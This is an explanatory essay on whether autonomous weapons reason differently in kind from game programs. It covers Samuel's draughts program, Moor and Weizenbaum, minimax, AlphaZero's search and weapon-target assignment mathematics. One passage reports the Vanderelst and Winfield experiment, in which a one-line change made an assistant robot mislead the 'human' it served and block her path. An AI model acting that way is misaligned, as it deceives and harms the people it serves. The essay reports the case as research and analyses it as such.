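# Does a machine deciding whether to shoot reason differently in kind from a machine choosing a game move?

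## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference in kind?

Machine ethics, a branch of philosophy, asks how machines might make choices with moral stakes and whether people should let them. One recurring question is whether a weapon that picks its own targets reasons differently in kind from a program that plays draughts (checkers in the United States). Both can compare the available options and take whichever scores best. If that description is complete, choosing whether to kill someone is the same kind of reasoning as choosing where to move a piece, only with more at stake. Philosophers who think it is incomplete disagree about what it leaves out.

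In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM described the draughts program that philosophers have discussed most. It learned to play better than he could. On each turn, it generates the possible moves, follows them several turns ahead, scores each resulting position, and plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well. The score is a weighted sum of features of the board, mainly how many pieces each side has left. The rule for calculating it is an *evaluation function*, which a game program uses to estimate how good a position is for a player before the game has ended.

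One weapon in the comparison is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that US warships carry against missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages these targets, then checks for a kill. Unlike Phalanx, which defends a ship, the Russian V2U goes looking for targets. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to dive into. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* dates its deployment to February 2025 and describes it as reportedly able to select and attack targets without an operator.

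An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is close to the US Department of Defense's wording, but there is no internationally agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. It also notes that the American definition depends on the human operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon can therefore count as autonomous without doing anything that resembles deliberation. The wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

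Three more terms describe exactly what the machines have in common. An *objective function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which a system tries to make as large or as small as it can. *Optimisation* is searching the available options for the one that scores best on an objective function. It is a form of *instrumental reasoning*, which is working out how to reach a goal that the reasoner takes as given. Samuel's program shows that the goal comes entirely from outside the machine. He wrote that reversing the sign of the term that counts pieces makes the same program play "give-away" draughts, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and that the program improves at this with practice.

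*Moral deliberation* is working out what one ought to do in light of moral reasons, including whether to pursue a goal at all. A *moral reason* is a consideration that counts for or against an act regardless of what the agent wants. For example, a gunner who sees that an approaching boat carries fishermen has a moral reason not to shoot, because shooting would kill them, even if he wants to shoot.

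The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, does not build this contrast into her definitions. She works from a theory that goes back to David Hume, on which a reason for action is a belief together with a "pro-attitude" such as a desire. For example, someone has a reason to go to the library if she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes that the library has it. A moral reason has the same two parts, such as the judgement that it is good to maximise pleasure and the belief that donating to charity would do that. A chess computer can then have a reason too, if it is fair to describe it as wanting to win and believing that a certain move will help. On a view often ascribed to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the description is fair whenever it helps people predict what the machine will do.

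The comparison depends largely on which sense of "reason" a writer means. In Hume's sense, a reason explains why an agent acted, and here the gunner and the two machines look fairly similar. In the other sense, a reason is something that actually counts for or against the act, and whether a machine can respond to reasons of this kind remains open.

### Whether a game program decides anything

The comparison assumes that the game program makes decisions, which is not obvious. James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it is just selecting a course of action, as when a volunteer in a card trick picks any card. In the broad sense, it is investigating the possible courses of action, evaluating them, and selecting one on that basis. A sceptic can accept that people use computers to make decisions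 in the narrow sense, as they use coins, but still deny that computers make decisions in the broad sense.

Moor's answer was Samuel's program, which has to analyse the situation, discover what moves are available, evaluate them and select one. He called this "a paradigm of decision making". The program cannot simply run through every possible game, which Samuel estimated would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves and take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries. It scores positions with a polynomial. People do not usually play that way, but Moor pointed out that a person could, only more slowly.

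Some of the supporting facts need correcting. Moor wrote that the program had beaten a human champion, but according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* page, the opponent, Robert Nealey, first won the Connecticut title in 1966, four years after the game. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight games it played against the two contenders for the world title. Draughts is also no longer intractable, since *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) established that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. None of this weakens the argument, because it rests on how the program arrives at its move, and even weak players make decisions.

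Moor considered two objections to his view. One is that deciding has to be conscious. He replied that people often choose food or clothes without any awareness of why, and make complex driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else, so consciousness cannot be essential. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the examples show only that a being who is conscious much of the time can make some decisions without noticing, not that a thing that is never conscious can make any.

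Moor argued that a computer can make decisions itself, rather than only the humans who use it. He distinguished the power to decide from the ability. Many people may have the ability to make US presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. The president is still a decision-maker even though Americans use a president for this purpose, and people can hand decision-making power to a computer in the same way. Misselhorn supports him by noting that the designers of a chess program cannot anticipate every move it makes, and that it plays far better than they do. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself. The computer does seem to pick the move, but who answers for the move is a separate matter. Moor held that computers are causally responsible for their decisions but not legally or morally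 responsible.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Moor was arguing partly against Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later became a critic of his own field. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, some of which may be correct. But he argued, in a passage Moor quotes, that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

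In *A Response to John McCarthy*, his reply to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI research, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he argued that a computer's knowledge comes from an experience of the world that must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence must always be alien to ours "with respect to a certain range of human affairs".

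According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, Weizenbaum used "deciding" for computational activity that people can program, and "choosing" for what comes of judgement, which takes in emotions and other things that are not mathematical. This is a difference in kind, not degree. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum* reproduces his line "Computers and men are not species of the same genus". Weizenbaum and Moor both thought that computers decide, so they agreed on more than their tone suggests. They disagreed about whether deciding leaves out anything important.

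Moor replied that Weizenbaum confuses lack of information with lack of competence. An outsider may know too little about a culture to make decisions in it, but an informed outsider can be competent. A physician from elsewhere may make better medical decisions than anybody in a tribe, and a computer that never gets bacterial infections may be very good at making decisions about them. Moor also complained that Weizenbaum never says what "bases" means. It could mean the machine's internal operation or the justifications the machine might offer for its verdicts. In Moor's view, Weizenbaum had not shown that either must be unacceptable, and Moor could imagine a computer defending a legal verdict with detailed precedents or "a superb philosophical theory of justice".

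Moor has the stronger argument about the word "necessarily". Weizenbaum gave a reason to think that a machine's knowledge would be different from ours, but no reason to think that the difference would be unacceptable. Moor's medical examples favor his case, though, because doctors and patients mostly agree on what a cure is, whereas Moor himself classed judging and psychiatry as work with "fuzzy standards", where it is hard to mark a decision right or wrong.

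And Weizenbaum had another objection that better information would not meet. In the reply to McCarthy he opposed psychotherapy by computer even if it "cured" people, because he feared that it would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. This concerns what the machine's treatment does to the person on the receiving end. It could hold even if the machine reasoned exactly as a good therapist does, so it is a case for keeping machines out of some jobs and not, by itself, evidence that they reason differently. (Moor had a prohibition of his own: computers should never choose our basic goals and values.)

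### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In a 2006 article, *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, Moor sorted ethical agents into four kinds. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, went over the same ladder with examples:

- An ethical impact agent is any agent whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A computerised watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
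- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. A cash machine has to give out the right amount of money.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor thought such machines still futuristic. He imagined a robot that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and has to settle whom to help first.
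- A full ethical agent can make ethical judgements about a wide variety of situations and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Phalanx is at least an ethical impact agent, since its fire can kill. Some weapons software might rank higher. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" as an early candidate for an explicit agent, though one limited to the ethics of war. The governor imposes the rules of war as constraints on what an autonomous weapon may do.

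Misselhorn explains the explicit agent by comparing it to a chess program, although the program has no ethics in it. Both recognise the relevant information, process it and come to a decision. Moor relied on the same comparison. He argued that a chess computer plays without consciousness, and nobody says it cannot play championship chess because it lacks free will. What matters is that it gets adequate information and processes it well, and he saw no reason why ethics should be different. This argument works only if ethics is like chess in that nothing about the player matters except the moves. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that is true of moral choice.

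The differences between levels also vary in size. Moor allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and Formosa and Ryan treat explicit agents as a spectrum from machines for a single domain to fully general ones. People want a sharp break at the top level. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues against Moor that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. If that is right, the draughts program and the weapon belong in the same category, but only because neither is an agent.

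### Degree and kind

Suppose one guest says there is a 60% chance that she will come to dinner, another says 95%, and a third promises to come. The first two answers differ in degree. The promise differs from them in kind because it gives the host a claim on the guest, which a forecast does not, however confident it is. The test is whether more of the same would turn one thing into the other. The difference between a game program's reasoning and moral deliberation is one of degree if more speed, more data and more features in its evaluation function would lead the program to deliberate morally, and one of kind if it would still lack something that moral deliberation has.

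But the answer can depend on how the reasoners are described. Moor remarked in 1979 that when asked whether a computer decides on the same basis as a human, one can almost always answer either way. Samuel's program looks ahead a few moves, as a human player does, but it scores positions with a polynomial, which a human player does not. So a claim that two reasoners differ in kind is not very informative unless it specifies how they differ.

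It is also easy to confuse the comparison between a weapon and a game program with the comparison between moral deliberation and optimisation. If a weapon only optimises, it reasons just as the game program does, but moral deliberation may still differ in kind from what both machines do. Someone who thinks that killing calls for moral deliberation would then object to the weapon precisely because it reasons like the game program.

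A difference could lie in any of six places, and finding one in the first would not settle the others:

1. The procedure might differ, if deciding whether to shoot involves steps that choosing a move does not.
2. The problem might have a different shape, since a game comes with fixed rules and an agreed way of winning, and a battlefield may not.
3. Moral demands might take a form, such as a flat prohibition, that a quantity to be maximised cannot capture.
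4. Moral deliberation might include the power to question the goal, where optimisation takes the goal as given.
5. Motives might matter, if a moral decision-maker has to care about the people affected and act because of the considerations that make the act right.
6. Responsibility might matter, if a decision to kill requires someone who can answer for it and a move in a game does not.

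## How does each machine arrive at its choice?

If deciding whether to shoot and choosing a game move require different procedures, the difference should show up in how the machines work. Researchers have published the methods game programs use and the mathematics for matching weapons to targets, so readers can follow both step by step.

### Looking ahead in a game

Samuel's draughts program and most later chess programs look ahead using a method called *minimax*. The program builds a tree of possible games, with the present position at the root. The program's legal moves branch off from the root, the opponent's replies branch off from those moves, and so on. The program then scores the positions at the far end of the tree, giving high scores to those that favour it, and works backwards. Where the opponent is to move, the program assumes that the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest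 score, and gives the position that score. Where the program is to move, the position gets the score of the best move available. The name comes from this alternation between minimum and maximum.

Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, gives an example in which the program has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The opponent's best replies would limit the program's score to 1, 2 and 1 respectively, so the program plays the middle move. It would do so even if one of the other moves could score far higher against a careless opponent. Plaat calls minimax a kind of self-play because the imagined opponent uses the same procedure as the program and plays equally well.

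Chess, like draughts, has too many possible games to search in full (Plaat puts the tree at about 10<sup>47</sup> positions), so the program stops after a set number of moves and applies its evaluation function to whatever position it has reached. The usual form is a weighted sum like Samuel's:

h(s) = c<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub>(s) + c<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub>(s) + … + c<sub>n</sub>f<sub>n</sub>(s)

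where s is the position, each f is a feature of it, such as the safety of the king, and each c is that feature's weight. These scores are crude, and the team behind Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, spent years refining theirs.

The program can also skip much of the tree. Once it finds one reply that makes a move worse than a move it has already examined, it can drop the worse move without checking the other replies. In the best case, this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, finds the best move in a tree with a million end positions by looking at about a thousand of them.

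### How AlphaZero chooses

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a neural network instead of a hand-written evaluation function (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). A neural network is a very large formula whose parameters change during training. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a single number, v. The probabilities serve as a first guess at which moves deserve attention. The number v estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

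The program then plays out a series of imagined continuations from the present position, 800 per move during training. At each position along the way it picks the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a)

Q is the estimated value of the move and U is a bonus for exploring it. *Chess AI* (2021) gives the bonus as

U(s, a) = C(s) × P(s, a) × √(Σ<sub>b</sub> N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The symbols mean the following:

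- s is the position, a is the move under consideration, and b runs over all the legal moves from s.
- Q(s, a) is the average of the network's estimates v over the positions that the search has reached so far by playing a.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave to a before any search.
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a from s, so Σ<sub>b</sub> N(s, b) is the number of tries for all moves together.
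- C(s) controls how much exploration counts. It equals log((1 + N(s) + c<sub>base</sub>) / c<sub>base</sub>) + c<sub>init</sub>, where N(s) is the number of visits to s and the two c's are constants that the designers choose. It rises slowly as the search goes on.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, the same rule uses P to favour moves that look promising and the visit counts to favour moves the search has neglected. Suppose C is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move X has had 96 of them, with an average value of 0.50 and a prior probability of 0.9. Move Y has had only 4, with an average of 0.45 and a prior of 0.1. The bonus for X is 0.9 × 10 / 97, or about 0.09, so its total is 0.59. The bonus for Y is 0.1 × 10 / 5, or 0.20, so its total is 0.65. The search therefore tries Y next, although X has the higher average. After three more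 tries of Y, if its average has not changed, its total falls to about 0.58 and the search goes back to X.

Each time the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path to it. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move it tried most often.

The network begins with random parameters and learns by playing against itself. Under the rules, each game ends with a result of −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the parameters to bring v closer to that result and the first-guess probabilities closer to the moves the search favoured. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

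AlphaZero averages the values of the positions below a move, whereas minimax passes a single score up the tree. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging lets the network's errors cancel out, while minimax carries the largest errors to the top. Even so, AlphaZero's type of search converges on the minimax value in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced MuZero.

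AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions without being given the value of a queen, and some philosophers see this as a hint that moral judgement might be learnable too. But people defined what counts as winning, and training doesn't change that definition.

### Assigning interceptors to missiles

An air-defence battery may face many incoming missiles at once and has to decide which interceptor to send at which. In operations research, the mathematical study of how to allocate resources, this is the *weapon-target assignment problem*. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, state the basic version as finding the assignment that minimises

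Σ<sub>j</sub> V<sub>j</sub> × Π<sub>i</sub> (1 − p<sub>ij</sub>)<sup>x<sub>ij</sub></sup>

Here i runs over the weapons and j over the targets. V<sub>j</sub> is the value of destroying target j, and p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that weapon i would destroy it. The variable x<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. When x<sub>ij</sub> is 0, the term in brackets is 1 and doesn't affect the product (Π), so the product is the probability that target j survives everything fired at it. Multiplying this by the target's value and adding up over all targets (Σ) gives the total value expected to survive. Each weapon has to go to exactly one target.

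Suppose two missiles are approaching a city. Planners have given missile A a value of 10 and missile B a value of 6. Interceptor 1 stops A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.5. Interceptor 2 stops A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. There are four possible assignments:

| Interceptor 1 goes to | Interceptor 2 goes to | Value expected to get through |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5 |
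| B | A | 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7 |
| A | A | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 6 = 6.8 |
| B | B | 10 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 11.5 |

The program sends interceptor 1 to A and interceptor 2 to B.

The same table could come from a board game. Two enemy pieces are about to reach a player's back row, where one would score 10 points and the other 6. The player has two guards and a ten-sided die. Guard 1 captures the 10-point piece on a roll of 8 or less and the 6-point piece on 5 or less. Guard 2 needs 6 or less for the 10-point piece and 5 or less for the 6-point piece. A player who wants to concede as few points as possible on average gets the same four totals, 5, 7, 6.8 and 11.5, and makes the same choice, so the same program could solve both problems.

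In this game, unlike in chess, nobody replies to the player's choice, so the calculation involves chance but no opponent. That does not separate weapons from games, because many games involve dice and some researchers model the weapons problem as a contest with an attacker. Pytlak and colleagues think such models require assumptions too simple for real operations.

The moral questions in the missile case lie outside the calculation. Someone settled them beforehand by putting A and B on the target list and giving them values of 10 and 6. Suppose A is heading for a command post and B for a block of flats. The values then reflect a judgement about how much the people in the flats matter compared with the command post. If the planners had given B a value below 2.4, the best assignment would send both interceptors to A and leave B unopposed. At a value of 2, for example, the expected loss is 2.8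 if both interceptors go to A and 3 if one goes to each missile. Whoever chose B's value also decided, perhaps without realising it, whether the people in the flats got any defence, and the program only worked out the consequence. If B were really an airliner listed by mistake, the program would treat it like any other object with a value and a probability.

The program does not decide whether to shoot, either. In the version above, it must assign every weapon to a target. A designer could allow for holding fire by adding an imaginary target worth nothing, but choosing it would never improve the result, because an extra shot in this formula can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. Holding fire could improve the result only if the designer added a penalty for shooting, such as one for the danger to people beneath the debris. The designer could also forbid certain shots, as in Arkin's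 ethical governor.

Attack and defence also pose the same mathematical problem. Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, studied the attacking version, which aims to maximise the total value of the targets destroyed. The value destroyed and the value that survives always add up to the same total, so maximising one minimises the other. The researchers trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward, and compared it with a conventional solver. The network's assignments were nearly as good and took about a thousandth of the time to compute. Speed matters because the missiles would have only 8 to 16 seconds between getting a view of their targets and reaching them.

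The simulator in that study drew target values at random for each practice strike, from 1 up to a maximum of between 10 and 15, with low values more common than high ones. It also gave the network a wrong value for a target 10% of the time, to imitate a faulty sensor. The network learned to assign missiles well without anyone having to decide what made one target worth more than another.

Current work mainly concerns scale and timing. Recent methods can solve the basic problem with more than 10,000 weapons and targets. In a paper dated 1 December 2026, Pytlak and colleagues deal with the harder case in which new targets keep appearing at random. Their program uses a receding horizon, meaning that it plans several stages ahead, acts on the first stage, and then plans again with whatever has changed. A chess program similarly searches several moves ahead, plays one, and searches again after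 the reply.

A system may produce its own target list and values, rather than relying on a person to type in every V. The same paper places assignment third in a cycle of four tasks, and software can do much of the work in the first two. Threat assessment estimates an approaching object's identity and intent from evidence such as its trajectory and its distance from the defended zone. Target selection then picks what to destroy first, typically whatever poses the greatest threat. But someone still had to write the rule that turns a type of aircraft and a flight path into a level of threat, and to decide that targets should be ranked by threat. These choices are harder to notice than a typed number because people make them before the day the system is used.

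### One line of code

In the missile problem, the values represent military importance. Such values can also represent a person's interests, as they do in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018). Vanderelst and Winfield based their experiment on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. A robot that can see through the cups could help the player, but it could also use the knowledge in other ways.

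The experiment used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. A red one stood in for the human player and a blue one was the assistant. Two marked spots on the floor of a small arena replaced the cups, and a player chose a spot by walking onto it. The correct spot brought a reward and the other a penalty. The assistant knew which was which, but the "human" set off towards one of them without knowing.

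About once a second, the assistant's software went through three steps:

1. A generation module listed five candidate actions: do nothing, walk to the left spot, walk to the right spot, point to the left spot, or point to the right spot.
2. A prediction module simulated each action. It took the human to be heading for whichever spot lay closest to her direction of travel. It also assumed that the robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other, and that the human would go wherever the assistant pointed.
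3. An evaluation module gave each predicted outcome a desirability value. The assistant carried out the action with the highest value, provided that the best and worst values differed by more than 0.2.

To get the desirability value, the evaluation module first scored the outcome separately for the human and for the assistant. For each of them it computed

q = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(d − t)</sup>)

where d is the distance between that robot's final position and the incorrect spot, and β and t are constants set to 10 and 0.25. A robot that ends up on the incorrect spot gets a score of about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away gets more than 0.99. A single line of code then turned the two scores into one value for the action.

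In the helpful version, that line set the value equal to the human's score. When the human headed for the wrong spot, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one, and she changed course. When she was already heading for the right spot, it did nothing.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the line to set the value to the assistant's own score. The assistant now walked to the correct spot itself whatever the human did, and blocked her way if she was heading there too. Finally, they set the value to the negative of the human's score. If she was heading for the correct spot, the assistant pointed to the wrong one and she followed its advice. If she was already heading for the wrong spot, it left her alone. It never went to the correct spot itself, because its own score no longer affected the value.

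The "human" was a robot programmed to obey, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a lying assistant. It does show that the same mechanism can produce both helpful and harmful behaviour. Vanderelst and Winfield call this "hardly surprising" and worry mostly about security, because a hacker who reaches the line of code that holds a robot's ethics can turn the robot against the people it serves. They doubt the wisdom of building ethical decision-making into machines such as driverless cars.

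The minus sign matters most for the comparison with games, because Samuel made the same change to get give-away draughts. Both machines work out how to bring about whatever outcome scores highest, and any outcome can be made to score highest. The experiment therefore shows that the search through the five actions did not make the helpful robot's behaviour moral, if it was moral at all. People are partly like this too. A nurse and a poisoner may both need to know what dose is fatal, and they may reason about it in the same way. So the experiment does not show that machines lack something that people have.

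### Whether an ethical decision has to build expertise

An earlier robot of Winfield's had already prompted debate about this. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena with a virtual hole in the floor. One robot, A, had to reach a goal on the far side of the hole. Another, H, stood in for a human who could not see the hole and was heading for it. Every half second, A simulated about 30 possible actions up to ten seconds ahead and rated how dangerous each would be for itself and for H.

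The paper illustrates the method with four actions, rated from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

| Action of robot A | Danger to A | Danger to H |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under the rule, if the human is equally safe whatever A does, A picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the human. In this case A goes ahead and to the right, risking a low-speed collision to knock H off course. In the experiment A rescued H every time. The researchers then added a second "human", H2, at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one in about 58% and both in 9%. When it saved neither, it had often turned from one to the other until it was too late. It succeeded when small accidents of timing made it detect one human's danger before the other's.

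On his blog, Winfield (2014) wrote that the team had set out to test a robot that could predict consequences and "ended up building a minimally ethical robot". Without H, the same software just keeps A out of the hole, which is ordinary safety engineering. The word "ethical" became tempting because the team added a column for someone else's danger and gave it priority. Winfield and colleagues said in the paper that they did not mean ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept.

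Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, think it is misleading to suggest that the hole robot made ethical decisions. They accept that computers make decisions, since computers choose between options. But they hold that ethical decisions differ in quality from other decisions, because an ethical decision must be part of a process in which the agent develops ethical expertise. On their account, a machine needs some ability to reprogram itself so that it does better in future situations. The hole robot kept no record of its rescues and failures, so it would dither between H and H2 on the thousandth run just as it did on the first.

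This is a real shortcoming, since a person who had let two people fall into a hole would surely think about what to do next time. But the criterion probably doesn't separate ethical decisions from others. If an engineer added a few lines of code so that A recorded each failure and set off slightly earlier on the next run, A would soon save more people. Its choices would then be part of a process of getting better at rescues, but Samuel's program got better at draughts in the same way, by adjusting its numbers after experience. If such a process is enough to meet the criterion, then the criterion separates machines that learn from machines that don't, and game programs were among the first machines to learn.

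Miller and colleagues could reply that the improved robot gets better at rescuing people, not at ethics. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, which extends Winfield's work, shows why the distinction matters. In it, one robot calls out "danger!" to another that stands in for a human. If the other answers "ok, understood", the first reclassifies the human from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets her walk on. The new classification matters morally, but the robot still judges outcomes by the same standard.

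So ethical expertise would have to include a better grasp of what matters, not only of how to achieve it. The criterion then becomes circular, because nobody can tell which changes are improvements without already knowing what makes a decision ethically good. If the Nao robot with the minus sign practised for a year, it would become an expert at misleading people. It would have gained this expertise through decisions that affect others, but the expertise would hardly be ethical.

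Applied strictly, the criterion would also exclude some ethical decisions that people make. A woman who drowns while pulling a child out of a canal has made an ethical decision, even though she will never make another and learns nothing from this one. If her decision counts because it drew on expertise she had built up earlier, then a machine trained on moral cases could also qualify, even if its makers had since stopped training it, as DeepMind stopped training AlphaZero before its matches.

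A more modest defence of the hole robot, which Winfield quotes in a post on Robohub, holds up better. On this view, the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions, but cannot choose the right action all things considered. This is accurate, but it leaves open whether including a consideration in a calculation is enough to count as attending to it.

### What the same procedure proves

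All of these machines list their options, give each one a number and take the best, but the details differ a good deal. Minimax passes one score up a tree, AlphaZero averages many scores, the assignment program multiplies probabilities, and the robots simulate bodies moving across a floor. Moor observed that whether computers and people work on "the same basis" depends on how they are described, and the same is true of any two of these machines.

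None of these descriptions separates the weapons from the games, which counts against a difference in kind. The missile program works identically to the dice game program and quite unlike a chess program. The network that assigns hypersonic missiles learned by reinforcement, as AlphaZero did, so it has more in common with AlphaZero than with a conventional solver for its own problem. Any difference in kind between the weapon's reasoning and the game program's would have to lie somewhere other than the procedure.

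It does not follow that moral deliberation is optimisation. Pytlak and colleagues point out that weapon-target assignment belongs to the same family of problems as choosing where to build facilities and planning radiation treatment, and that methods developed for one can carry over to the others. A doctor planning a course of radiation and an officer planning an air defence may therefore use the same mathematics, but that does not mean they face the same moral question. Similarly, if an officer deciding whether to fire did all the sums in the missile table, that would not show that her deliberation consisted only of those sums.

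Moor thought that asking about the basis of a decision was usually unhelpful. He cared whether the basis reliably led to reasonable performance, including good justifications where relevant. The assignment program does well on part of this test. Its calculation fully explains why it sent both interceptors to A when B had a value of 2, because 2.8 is less than 3. But someone living in the flats who asked why B had a value of 2 would get only the number. A draughts program also can't explain why a player should want to capture pieces, but in that case the rules of the game are a sufficient reason.

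## Is deciding whether to shoot a problem of the same shape as a game?

The rules of a game settle more than what counts as winning. A chess player has a complete list of legal moves, about 35 in a typical position, and can see the whole board. Both players have agreed to play, and after enough games anyone can tell which is better. Chess programs rely on all of this, but someone deciding whether to shoot has much less of it.

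A decision about whether to shoot has no fixed list of moves. This is easy to overlook because the program that assigned interceptors to missiles did have one, but its designers wrote that list and left out holding fire. An officer watching a suspicious building could fire, wait, ask for a newer photograph, send a patrol, telephone someone in the village, or do something nobody has thought of yet. Her knowledge of the building comes from sensors and files, either of which may be wrong, whereas a chess program is given the correct identity of every piece.

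It is also less obvious in war than in a game what counts as winning. A draughts player who has captured all the opponent's pieces has won. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", and that the war went on. US and Israeli forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use targeting systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The number of targets struck is easy to maximise, but doing so does not necessarily achieve the war's aims.

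### Clear and fuzzy standards

In his 1979 article, Moor distinguished between decisions under *clear standards* and *fuzzy standards*. Under clear standards, people can sort every decision, or every series of decisions, into correct and incorrect. One of his examples is betting on a horse, which either wins or doesn't. If a bettor keeps picking winners, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions are hard to sort this way, as when a professor assigns grades. Nobody can count how many grades are correct, so anyone who doubts the professor's competence has to look at the justifications for particular grades.

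Draughts has clear standards, since a series of moves either leads to a win or does not. Moor thought that people could also judge a computer's decisions under fuzzy standards. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that used more than 200 rules to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. Its record could not be completely clear, because experts sometimes disagreed about the right treatment, but it could explain how it had reached a conclusion and why it had requested a particular piece of information. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

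Moor added that justifications matter even under clear standards if the record is missing or people don't trust it. This is often the case in war. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. A building either was or wasn't an arms store, but if nobody goes back to find out, the people or software that picked it will never have a record.

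### One attack under the laws of war

A drone crew finds a lorry that seems to be carrying rocket tubes. Two men are working on it beside a farmhouse with washing on the line. Before firing, the crew and its commanders have to answer several legal questions. According to the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, they must establish first that the weapon is lawful and then that the target is, before considering the incidental harm to civilians. Some of these questions are factual, and others require an evaluation, meaning a judgement about what matters or how much.

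*Distinction* is the rule that attacks may be aimed only at combatants and military objects. Whether the lorry carries rockets or drainpipes is a factual question, and whether the two men are soldiers is mostly one too. But one of them might be a local driver paid to bring ammunition. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about how closely someone has to be involved for that. Even if a camera shows what the driver is doing, somebody still has to decide whether it is enough to make him a target.

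*Proportionality* is the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage expected. To apply it, the crew has to forecast how many people in the farmhouse the blast would kill and what destroying the launcher would achieve. Both forecasts are factual, though the second is hard to check because nobody finds out what the launcher would otherwise have done. The crew then has to evaluate whether the harm would be excessive, and the rule doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage justifies. Three civilian deaths might be excessive if the launcher is empty, but not if it is about to fire on a town.

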